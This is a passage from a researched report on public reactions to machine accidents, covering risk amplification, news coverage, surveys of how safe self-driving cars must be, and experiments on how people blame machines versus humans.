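Public pressure also made the clean-up stricter. The IAEA wrote that officials set radiation limits substantially lower than the best balance of costs and benefits would have required. The strict limits were why the clean-up produced so much waste, 3,500 cubic metres, which then had to be put somewhere. The state of Rio de Janeiro quickly banned the burial of nuclear waste on its territory.

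Petterson attributed the economic losses to perceived risk, but some of the caution was reasonable. Caesium had been spreading through the city for about two weeks before anyone knew. About one in 450 of the people officials checked was contaminated, so wanting a check was sensible. A shopper in São Paulo had no way to test a shirt or a sack of rice. The avoidance became harder to defend once officials had found and isolated all the contaminated areas, which took two weeks. Petterson compared sales and bookings with their normal levels rather than with levels in a similar state, so the accident may not explain all of the losses.

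Nevada's nuclear waste office helped pay for both the 1988 framework and the research in Goiânia. Congress had just chosen a site in Nevada as the only candidate for a national nuclear waste repository, so the state had reason to want evidence that small radiation accidents do great economic damage. But the office's longer report, *Goiania Incident Case Study* (State of Nevada NWPO, 1988), concluded that a single nuclear accident was unlikely to significantly shift established patterns such as tourism.

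### Evidence from news coverage

The Goiânia accident shows that a reaction can spread far beyond the people harmed, but not how much of the spread was due to news coverage. Evidence collected over time is more useful for answering that. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study of attitudes to genetically modified food by Frewer, Miles and Marsh. When media attention to the food's risks increased, people saw more risk and less benefit in it. As coverage declined, perceived risk fell again, but perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year. If coverage of crashes has the same effect, people could stop fearing driverless cars and still see less benefit in them.

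For AI, the largest comparison of news with public discussion is Korean. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, collected 56,468 articles that mentioned generative AI and appeared on Naver, the country's biggest news portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected 68,393 of the comments that readers had liked most. A language model sorted the sentences of the articles, and separately the comments, into topics. Kim and Jung then converted the topics and the definitions of 22 known AI risks into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and calculated how similar they were:

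similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

A score of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little in common. Kim and Jung treated scores of at least 0.5 as meaningful. The news articles were closest to cybersecurity (0.576) and misuse (0.558), while the comments were closest to misuse (0.507) and the disruption of industries (0.506). Job losses ranked fourth for the comments but were not among the top five for the news. The most common subject in the comments was the short selling of shares. Kim and Jung concluded that the media amplified risks but had a limited effect on public discussion, since commenters often did not take up the topics the press emphasized.

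The result is modest evidence against the idea that the press decides what people worry about. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no objective measure of amplification. Their scores measure whether texts are about similar things, not how alarmed people are, so a comment ridiculing the fear of job losses could score as high as one expressing it. The comments also came only from people who chose to comment on news articles. The study followed a technology for 18 months, whereas backlash often begins with a single accident.

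How much attention an accident gets also depends on what else is happening. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, analysed 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021. They searched for general terms such as "uncertainty" and "harm" instead of the name of one hazard, so they could compare hazards. Fourteen events stood out from the usual level of risk news. During the COVID-19 pandemic, coverage of other risks shrank. A robotaxi injury in a quiet month might therefore get far more coverage than the same injury during a pandemic, even if people felt the same about machines.

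Research on news about automated vehicles has mostly measured how coverage changes over time. Lesteven and Thebert (2022) gathered more than 2,600 French press articles and 43,000 tweets from December 2017 to May 2018, along with 2,200 earlier articles, and found that media interest grew steadily but with sharp peaks. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examines 75 automated-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025, which produced 565 media reports, and benchmarks them against the collision and mileage reports that companies must file with the California DMV. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat, but the number per mile fell. If a fleet doubles its mileage while its crash rate per mile halves, the number of crashes stays the same, and a newspaper reader sees no sign that the cars have become safer.

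Neither study included crashes by human drivers. Finding out whether the press treats machines differently would require matching automated and human-driven crashes by injury, place and date, and then counting the stories about each, which no study appears to have done.

In May 2018 Elon Musk complained that a Tesla crash which broke someone's ankle was front-page news, while a whole year's road deaths in the United States got almost no coverage. Jalopnik's *The Problem Isn't Media Coverage Of Semi-Autonomous Car Crashes* disputed the complaint and questioned his figures of one death per 320 million miles for Tesla and one per 86 million for other cars. Even accurate comparisons of this kind may not calm anyone. The 1988 paper gives the example of a regulator who announces that a contaminant poses a very low risk compared with other risks. The public may take this to mean that the people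 in charge do not care who gets hurt.

### What machine incidents supply

If the framework is right, several features of a driverless-car crash should make it more likely to be amplified than an ordinary crash. Without matched comparisons, we can only infer the effects of these features.

Novelty is the most obvious of these features. Someone who has driven for 20 years can weigh a report of a crash against thousands of uneventful trips, but few people have such experience with driverless cars. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites research suggesting that media coverage influences opinion especially when people have little personal experience of a technology.

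Driverless cars also carry cameras, so a recording of the crash usually exists. Video makes a story more dramatic and easier to share. The 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues describes a study of forest-fire haze and dengue fever in which social media shaped people's sense of risk much more than traditional media did, possibly because people could easily share pictures of the haze. But the company owns the car's recording and can dampen the story by withholding it. If the public later finds out, the concealment becomes a second story. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, identifies distrust of institutions and their managers as an important factor in amplification.

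Reporters can keep following a named company after a crash. Most human drivers who injure someone are unknown to the public, and interest ends with an arrest or an insurance claim. A robotaxi company has investors, permits, executives and cars in other cities, so one crash can lead to hearings, recalls and resignations, each of which is news. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts that after the Cruise crash, the company was fined and settled with the victim for roughly $10 million, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. A company can also become a symbol in a local argument about technology, as Waymo did when one of its cars killed KitKat, a San Francisco shop cat.

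The damage can reach other companies and even other technologies. The 2022 review summarizes work by Cox and colleagues, who held workshops in Britain about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Participants distrusted assurances that the methods were safe, partly because they remembered similar assurances about fracking for gas. A careful robotaxi company might face the same suspicion after a competitor's crash.

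Finally, a driverless car has no careless, drunk or tired driver to blame, so attention is likely to move to the software, the executives and the officials who issued the permit. When reporters write that a car hit a pedestrian in an ordinary crash, they leave out the driver. The same wording is accurate for a driverless car, and it leads readers to ask who built the car and who allowed it on the road.

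### Objections and replies

Critics have attacked the word "amplification" since 1988, when the sociologists Arie Rip and Steve Rayner published responses to the original paper. Calling a response amplified seems to require a correct level to compare it with. *It was like the Titanic*, a James Hutton Institute essay by a risk researcher, points out that the framework doesn't provide one. A researcher can count how often people mention the Zika virus on Twitter, but can't determine how many mentions are too many. The essay argues that, in practice, expert opinion becomes the standard and "amplified" becomes a way to dismiss everyone else's concerns. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, raise a similar concern that researchers tend to treat any loss of trust as a problem. Trusting a company less after it has withheld facts from regulators may simply be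 good judgment.

Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk. They thought amplification could correct technical assessments that leave out social and economic harms. But they also introduced the problem as strong reactions to risks that experts consider minor, which made expert judgment the baseline from the start. Busby and Duckett later proposed dropping the baseline and studying how groups come to see one another's responses as excessive. That avoids treating expert judgment as the standard, but then the framework can't show whether a reaction is outsized. Researchers who applied the framework to the opioid crisis similarly found that it helped them organize the history but not judge whether society had responded appropriately.

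The framework is also hard to prove wrong, because it can describe an uproar over a small accident as amplification and the lack of one over a large accident as attenuation. The essay adds that almost anything, including the sale of football shirts, has more consequences when it gets more publicity. Defenders reply that the framework is not a theory and was meant to organize findings and suggest hypotheses. That is fair, and some of those hypotheses can be tested, as the research on genetically modified food shows. But a successful test of a hypothesis lends little support to the framework, which would also have fit the opposite result.

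The third complaint is that the framework describes a world of newspapers and television. Defenders can reply that the 1988 paper already counted anyone who receives a message as a possible amplification station, which fits social media well. But the 2022 review concedes that ranking algorithms are a real problem for the framework. Because software now promotes some posts and hides others, and platforms profit from posts that cause outrage, the review questions whether the process is still "social".

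Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which a message about a controversial topic passed along a chain of people. According to the 2022 review, the messages became shorter and less accurate as they passed through 10 people. Other research in the review found that social media can amplify a risk for one audience while attenuating it for another. A post's reach is also a poor measure of its effect. Wardman and Löfstedt, cited in *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, argue that a message can spread more widely without causing greater amplification. A crash video with millions of views may therefore have frightened far fewer people.

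## Surveys: how safe people say machines must be

News coverage can show how much attention a crash gets, while surveys let researchers ask people directly how much risk they would accept before one happens. Most people say that a machine must drive much more safely than a person, although how much more safely depends heavily on how researchers ask.

### Acceptable risk in China and South Korea

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China but did not ask anyone to compare machines with human drivers. Each participant judged only one of the two, and the researchers made the comparison themselves. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, then ran the survey with 549 people in South Korea and analysed the answers from both countries. Interviewers recruited people in places such as parks, bus stations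 and shopping malls, so neither sample represents its country. The method had five steps:

1. Participants read statistics on road deaths and injuries. About half of them, chosen at random, considered ordinary traffic. The rest considered a future in which automated vehicles do the daily driving.
2. They saw a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. The death rates ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million.
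3. They marked each risk as one they would never accept, find hard to accept, find easy to accept or fully accept. The share of people who chose either of the last two answers is the acceptance rate.
4. The researchers fitted a curve for each kind of driving, showing how acceptance falls as the risk rises. They then used the curve in reverse, to find the death rate that a given share of people would accept.
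5. They divided the acceptable death rate for human driving by the one for automated driving.

For deaths in South Korea, the fitted curves were

human driving: A = −0.121 ln(f) − 0.891

automated driving: A = −0.096 ln(f) − 0.752

Here A is the acceptance rate, f is the yearly number of deaths per person, and ln is the natural logarithm. Setting A to 0.5 and solving for f gives the risk that half of the participants would accept. This is about 1 death per 100,000 people a year for human driving and 1 per 450,000 for automated driving, so by this measure the machine has to be about 4.6 times as safe. The ratio changes with the acceptance rate:

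| Share of people who accept the risk of death | Ratio, South Korea | Ratio, China |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Liu and colleagues summarized these results as a demand for automated vehicles to be four to five times as safe, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. The average ratios were lower for less serious harm. For injuries they were 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage they were 3.5 in both countries.

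The ratio comes from the acceptance curves, and no participant asked for a car that was four or five times as safe. It is large partly because acceptance changes slowly with risk. In the Korean curves, at 1 death per 100,000 people, acceptance is 50% for human driving and 35% for automated driving. Even a tenfold cut in deaths would raise acceptance of automated driving by only about 22 percentage points, so closing that 15-point gap would take a large improvement in safety. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people often misjudge very small numbers. Participants who saw little difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million would have flattened the curves and inflated the ratio.

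### Trust and fear

To find out why people accepted less risk from machines, Liu and colleagues asked students in both countries to imagine a taxi ride. Some read about a human driver and others about a self-driving car, both as safe as the average human driver. Another group of 120 Koreans read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. The table shows each group's average ratings from 1 to 10, adjusted for differences such as age and sex.

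| Rating | China, human | China, automated | South Korea, human | South Korea, automated | South Korea, automated and five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 6.38 | 5.37 | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Fear and dread | 3.96 | 6.31 | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 5.44 | 4.71 | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ride | not asked | not asked | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |

The self-driving car had a larger effect on fear than on trust, but lower trust explained more of the gap in risk acceptance. In China, trust was 1.00 point lower for the self-driving car, and each additional point of trust was associated with 0.47 more points of risk acceptance. Multiplying the two attributes 0.47 points of the 0.73-point gap to lower trust. For fear, the result of the same calculation was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both countries.

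Fear mattered more than trust when the Korean students rated their willingness to ride. It accounted for a drop of 1.19 points, compared with 0.39 for trust. A person can therefore find a machine's risk acceptable and still be too frightened to ride in it.

These calculations rely on correlations, so they can't prove that low trust caused low acceptance. Participants were also told that the two taxis were equally safe, but had no way to check. Some may have trusted the machine less because they didn't believe the claim, which would be reasonable if it came from a company selling rides.

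The safer taxi matched the human driver on risk acceptance, and Liu and colleagues took this as support for their ratio. The support is weak because they tested no smaller improvement. A taxi two or three times as safe might have matched the human driver too.

### The better-than-average effect and algorithm aversion

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) tested two possible reasons why people demand such high levels of safety, in three studies with 4,566 people. One was algorithm aversion, which other researchers had already found in tasks such as predicting students' performance and diagnosing illness. The other was the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average at many tasks, including driving.

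In the first study, 1,745 Americans imagined using a ride-hailing service. Half said how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and half answered the same question about a human driver whose safety the company had measured. They used a slider that ran from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Everyone also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if all Americans drove the way they themselves do, and the median answer was 66%.

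Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Among those asked about the self-driving car, people who believed they were more than 10% safer than the average driver had about one-tenth the odds of accepting it that others did.

The 11% figure is not evidence of a bias against machines, because even fewer people would ride with a human driver at that level of safety, though the difference was small enough to be chance. People were clearly less willing to ride with the machine than with an equally safe person only when both were 75% or 90% safer than average. Shariff and colleagues also suspected that many participants had misread the slider as a ranking of drivers. Anyone who did would have taken "10%" to mean safer than only a tenth of the population, and would have had good reason to refuse the ride.

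The first study also could not prove that most people overrate themselves, because most drivers can be safer than the average. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has 11, the average is two, and nine of the ten drivers have fewer crashes than average. The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 Americans what percentage of drivers they were safer than. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half, but the median participant claimed to be safer than 76%. People again demanded more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver, except at the lowest levels of safety. A few enthusiasts may explain the exception, since 19 people would ride in a self-driving car ranked at the very bottom for safety, but only one would ride with a human driver ranked there.

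In the third study, Shariff and colleagues tried to correct the bias. They recruited 1,925 people online in May 2018 and told half of them about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one of the examples. Those who were told rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers on average, compared with 73% for the others. They also set a lower standard for a human driver, but their standard for a self-driving car was not statistically significantly lower.

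This result weakens the claim that overconfidence makes people demand so much of machines. People answered both questions on similar sliders, so the link in the first two studies may instead have appeared because some people prefer high numbers. Algorithm aversion has better support, because participants were randomly assigned to a human or a machine and the difference appeared in all three studies. But all the questions were about an imaginary ride, and Shariff and colleagues caution that real choices could differ substantially.

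### Whether bad local driving makes people prefer AI

If people compare AI drivers with the human drivers around them, they might welcome AI more when the humans seem dangerous. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* tests this with a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024. Although the title refers to deterioration, the main measure was how serious people considered six local problems, such as speeding and drunk driving, not whether driving had become worse. The survey also asked whether AI would drive someone from place to place better or worse than a person would.

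Concern about local driving had two opposite effects in the statistical model. Among people with similar views of AI in general, those who were more worried about local driving rated AI drivers slightly higher, by 0.037 points on a four-point scale for each unit of concern. But worried people also tended to have a less favourable view of AI in general, which lowered their rating of AI drivers:

indirect effect = −0.075 × 0.338 ≈ −0.025

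total effect = 0.037 − 0.025 = 0.012

The total effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The split between the two effects is also uncertain, because a very weak unmeasured influence could explain the negative one. The survey therefore gives little reason to expect that complaints about human drivers will turn into support for automated ones.

### Polls before and after crashes

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has repeatedly asked Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The figures below come from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, Automotive Fleet (2023) and FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

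| AAA poll | Afraid to ride | Crashes since the previous poll shown |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber and Tesla deaths, March 2018 |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise crash, October 2023 |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Fear was 10 points higher in April than in December. The Uber crash may not have been the only cause, because a Tesla Model X driver also died in California in March (Insurance Journal, 2018). If the polls each surveyed about 1,000 people, as the following year's did (Insurance Journal, 2019), the rise was too large to be sampling error. But fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, so in April 2018 it was still lower than at the start of 2017.

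The loss of trust lasted at least a year. In early 2019, 71% of respondents were still afraid, and the difference from April 2018 was within the margin of error. By 2022 the share had fallen well below its level before the deaths, but it then rose by 13 points in a single year, more than it had after the Uber crash. This rise came before the Cruise crash, and AAA's director of automotive research said the organisation had not expected such a dramatic decline in trust.

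The Cruise crash had no visible effect on national polls. AAA's next poll found slightly less fear than the one before. The research company JD Power scores Americans' readiness for self-driving vehicles from 0 to 100. In a survey taken before the crash, the score was 37, down five points in two years, and JD Power (2023) partly blamed news coverage of robotaxi failures. The score was 39 in 2024 and again in April 2026, according to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). But national polls could easily miss a strong reaction in San Francisco, and polls a year apart could miss a brief one anywhere.

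Trust also changes slowly for reasons that yearly polls can't tie to a particular crash. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. They also increasingly preferred Level 2 systems, which a human driver supervises. A general dislike of machines would not explain why attitudes to cars and trains diverged.

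The latest polls still show widespread reluctance. AAA Idaho reported that 13% of Americans surveyed by AAA in 2025 would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier, but many more were still afraid. In February 2026, 71% of American adults said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable, according to *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), a Pew analysis based on 5,119 people. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy.

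### What people accept in practice

People keep using roads that are far more dangerous than they say is acceptable. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, half of the Korean participants would accept about 1 death per 100,000 people a year from human driving, but the actual rate was 8.5. Half of the Chinese participants would accept about 0.2, but the actual rate was 18.8, roughly 90 times as high.

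Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate the risk because they need the benefits of vehicles. If so, people answer surveys with the level of safety they would like, but their behaviour shows that they accept less when the alternative is to stay at home. They may likewise relax a demand that a machine be five times as safe once the machine is useful. Judging whether robotaxis already meet that standard requires crash records.

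Robotaxi ridership has grown as companies have expanded to more cities, but it remains low. Bishop reports that 5% of American adults, roughly 13 million people, had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026. Some of them may have been thinking of a supervised car, since only 58% of the people in JD Power's 2026 survey correctly identified full automation. Even in Los Angeles County, which already has robotaxis, only 5% of the 1,280 residents in a University of Southern California survey had recently used one (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

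People who have tried the cars are much more positive. In the Pew survey, 40% of them said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had not tried one. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) found that 76% of robotaxi riders were confident in fully automated vehicles, compared with 20% of others. Experience may reassure people, but people who were already comfortable were also more likely to take a ride, and neither survey followed the same people before and after their first trip.

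YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 even as more of them considered using it. Convenience or price may persuade people to ride with a company they do not much like.

Ridership shows only what passengers accept. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers share the risk without booking a ride, and in AAA's April 2018 poll, 63% of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle. Similarly, carrying goods by driverless truck was the use people in JD Power's 2026 survey were most comfortable with, but only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with such trucks.

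## Experiments on blame: when machines are judged more harshly than people, and when less

To learn how people judge a machine that has hurt someone, psychologists describe an invented accident to participants and ask who is to blame, changing only whether a person or a machine was driving. In most of these experiments, people blame a self-driving car a little more than a human driver for the same crash. But they often blame the machine less if a person shared control of it, and they tend to be less angry about hiring discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

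### One accident, two drivers

*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical story. A car is carrying a passenger slowly down a street lined with parked cars when a child runs out between two of them. The car swerves, misses the child and hits a parked car, slightly injuring the passenger.

The researchers randomly split 206 people in Britain into two groups. One group read that an experienced driver with an impeccable safety record was at the wheel, and the other read that an advanced computer system with an equally good record was driving. Everyone rated how much the driver or the system was to blame, and how far they would trust it to drive safely in future. Because the assignment was random, people who dislike technology should be about equally common in both groups, so a reliable difference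 in average blame should come from the description of the driver.

Each participant judged six accidents with three endings each. In the mildest ending of the child story, the car swerves and hits nothing. In the middle one, it damages the parked car but hurts nobody.

### Harsher judgments of the machine

In five of the six accidents, including the child story, participants blamed the computer more than the human driver. The difference was small, and who was driving accounted for about 4% of the variation in blame. When the car swerved and hit nothing, participants did not blame the computer more, although it had made the same decision at the same moment.

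Peng Liu, who also led the surveys of acceptable risk in China and South Korea, reported a similar result with Du in 2021. Their stories were about cars that share the driving with a person. According to the Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer for a crash caused by the automation more than they blamed a human driver for a crash caused by the driver. They also thought the victim of the automation deserved more compensation and judged the crash more severe, whether it injured or killed someone. Liu and Du suggested that automation provokes stronger negative feelings, which increase blame.

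But Zhang and colleagues point out that Liu and Du attributed the crash to a "malfunction" in the automated version of their story and to "inattentiveness" in the human version. Participants may have been reacting to the kind of fault as well as the kind of driver.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, in which human drivers and automated vehicles made the same mistakes in situations of varying difficulty. In both studies, participants blamed the machine more overall, although the result for simple situations in the second study was inconclusive. The published test statistics imply that who was driving accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in blame. In the second study, the type of situation accounted for about 28%. Average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations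 and 47 in complex ones.

The largest of these experiments had 2,647 participants from several countries. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) described a collision at a busy intersection between a second car and either a human-driven taxi or a self-driving car. The driver of the second car was injured. The story deliberately left out what had gone wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the self-driving car an average of 64.0 and the taxi driver 59.8. Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers:

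d = (64.0 − 59.8) / 26.1 ≈ 0.16

A d of 0.16 is small. If someone picked one participant at random from each group, the one who read about the self-driving car would give the higher rating about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

Participants then received five pieces of evidence about the crash and gave a final rating. Average blame rose to 72.9, but the difference between the car and the taxi driver disappeared. The first reports of a real crash are usually incomplete too, so this difference in blame may be largest in the days when a backlash begins. The experiment can't confirm this, because participants received all the evidence within one session.

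Studies don't all agree, even on crashes with a single driver. Stojilović and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Li, Zhao and others in which people blamed self-driving cars less than human drivers for injuring pedestrians.

### The path model of blame

These results are easier to interpret with a theory of how people decide whom to blame. In 2014 the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues proposed the path model of blame, in which an observer works through a series of questions:

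1. Did this agent cause the harm?
2. Did the agent cause it intentionally?
3. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Yanking a stranger backwards is intentional, but blame falls if the aim was to save the stranger from a speeding car.
4. If the harm was unintentional, did the agent have a duty to prevent it?
5. Could the agent have foreseen the harm and prevented it?

The damage to the parked car in the child story was unintentional, so an observer would skip the third question. Any driver has a duty to avoid a collision. The person and the computer differ mainly on the last question. A person needs time to react to a child who appears without warning, but many people expect a computer to react almost at once. An observer with no prejudice against machines could therefore apply the same rules to both and still blame the computer more.

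Stojilović and colleagues, who include Malle, used the model to design five pieces of evidence about whether the driver wanted the crash, intended it, could foresee it, could prevent it and tried to prevent it. Each participant received a random combination of answers. Most of the evidence changed blame in much the same way for the taxi driver and the self-driving car. For example, trying to avoid the crash clearly reduced blame for both.

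In one result that contradicted the model, participants blamed less capable drivers more. The researchers suspect their wording was responsible. They had described the driver's general driving ability, and a bad driver may seem blameworthy for being on the road at all.

### Foresight and expected capability

The Cardiff participants blamed the human driver more in only one accident, in which pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus into the path of the passing car. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human driver, but not a computer, to realise that passengers who have just left a bus may cross the road.

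A follow-up experiment with 200 new participants tested whether blame depends on what people think each driver is good at, by changing the clues that came before each accident. In a new version of the child story, the passenger sees a child on the left-hand pavement, and then a second child runs out from the right. In some versions, the first child is facing the road and waving, which suggests that a friend may be on the other side. In others, the first child is reading a book. Across four accidents, participants blamed the human driver more when the clues were strong and the computer more when they were weak. This reversal supports the idea, but it accounted for only 2% of the variation in blame, and its p-value of 0.032 means that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about three times in 100.

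The results of Franklin and colleagues do not fit this explanation well. Their participants blamed the machine more in both novel and complex situations. The researchers had expected people to be lenient with the machine in novel situations, such as having to break a traffic rule to pass a stationary vehicle, because software handles these poorly. They had expected people to be stricter with it in complex situations that call for quick calculation.

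The same participants thought a machine was more likely than a person to make a mistake, so high expectations of machines can't easily explain why they blamed it more. But the question about mistakes came after the crash stories, which may have influenced the answers. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even when they consider them worse drivers, but had no data to test this.

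Dislike of the technology does not explain the extra blame well either. If it did, people who distrusted self-driving cars should have blamed them most. In the first Cardiff experiment, people's prior trust in the technology had practically no relation to how much they blamed it. Franklin and colleagues found that people who trusted self-driving cars more also blamed them slightly more, perhaps because the crash disappointed them.

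People seem to judge machines more harshly than humans for breaking the law. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) studied manoeuvres a sensible driver might make in unusual circumstances, such as straddling a solid line to let an ambulance pass. People blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvre. When the manoeuvre was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. A company that programs its cars to bend traffic rules as people do may therefore face more blame after a crash, even if the decision was reasonable.

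### Intentions and outcomes

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) propose that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They based this on responses to dozens of stories about accidents, unfair decisions and other wrongs. They randomly assigned each of the 5,904 participants, all in the United States, to judge either humans or machines.

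In one story, a large tsunami is approaching a town. Either a politician or an algorithm can save half the residents for certain, or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the attempt to save everyone failed, participants judged the politician much more favourably than the algorithm. They seemed to give the politician credit for trying.

The researchers summarized such patterns in a statistical model. Participants' ratings of harm, intention and wrongness all ran from 0 to 1, and the model predicted wrongness from the other two:

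wrongness = b<sub>1</sub> × harm + b<sub>2</sub> × intention + b<sub>3</sub> × (harm × intention)

The full model also allowed for chance. The last term in the formula lets intention change how much harm matters. In the fitted model, the effect of harm on wrongness was

for a machine: 0.345 + 0.303 × intention

for a person: 0.182 + 0.513 × intention

In a pure accident, with an intention of 0, harm counts almost twice as much against a machine as against a person (0.345 versus 0.182), but in a completely intentional act it counts slightly more against the person (0.695 versus 0.648). The child story is close to a pure accident, so the model would help explain why the Cardiff participants blamed the computer more only when its swerve did some damage.

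In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo points out that how harshly people judge machines relative to humans depends on how intentional the act seems. A simple preference for humans would not produce this pattern, because it would make everything a machine did seem worse by the same amount.

The model includes participants' ratings of how harmful and how intentional the act was as if they were fixed facts about the story, but those ratings also changed when the actor was a machine instead of a person. Because of this serious weakness, which the model's creators acknowledge, its coefficients describe a pattern in the answers and do not prove how people reason.

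Other experiments give the proposal some support. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes work by Malle and colleagues on a runaway trolley. People expected a robot to sacrifice one person to save four, but judged a human less severely for declining to do so. In the experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, evidence that the crash was intentional raised blame by 11.9 points for the taxi driver and 5.8 for the self-driving car. This difference is in the direction the proposal predicts, but the researchers call it negligible, and it is unclear how participants understood a car crashing on purpose.

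### Discrimination and the algorithmic outrage deficit

If intentions matter more when we judge people than when we judge machines, then people should seem worse than machines when the wrong depends on a bad motive. Discrimination is a good test because it angers people partly through the prejudice they see behind it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies on hiring that disadvantaged women. In the first, 240 Americans read about either a human resources specialist or an algorithm that scanned applicants' CVs and rated each from one to five stars. The story resembled the case of a recruiting tool that Amazon developed and then abandoned. Later studies included employees of Norwegian technology firms and a sample designed to resemble the British population.

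Participants were less outraged when the algorithm discriminated than when a hiring manager did, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Two differences could have led them to be more outraged by the algorithm. It can discriminate against thousands of applicants, while one hiring manager might do so against hundreds. Its use in hiring was also unusual, and people tend to condemn unusual wrongs more strongly.

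People are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, which Bigman and colleagues call the algorithmic outrage deficit. They found that participants were less likely to see prejudice as the algorithm's motive, and that this difference explained the weaker outrage. A company also gained less credit for reducing gender inequality when an algorithm did it than when its employees did. A lack of perceived motive could explain both results, whereas general leniency towards machines could explain only the weaker outrage.

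Hidalgo and colleagues also found that participants judged machines more harshly than people in stories about physical injury, but less harshly in stories about unfairness. Differences in perceived intention explained most of the gap for unfairness but not for injury.

However, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) found the opposite about motive. In four studies with 1,252 participants, reported in the conference poster *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The conflict matters because perceived motive is the main explanation for the outrage deficit. People who think of an algorithm as carrying out its programmers' prejudices, or as copying years of biased decisions, might be just as angry at it as at a sexist manager. The eight studies are stronger evidence than the poster, because they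 used more varied samples and the researchers preregistered all but one, but they don't show that algorithms will always escape outrage.

Anger and blame may also follow different patterns. In an experiment with 250 participants, *Blame games* found that errors by humans provoked stronger negative emotions than errors by AI, whether the errors were minor or severe. Liu and Du suggested that people blame automation more because of negative emotion, but that can't be the reason if the *Blame games* result holds for car crashes.

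### When a person and a machine share control

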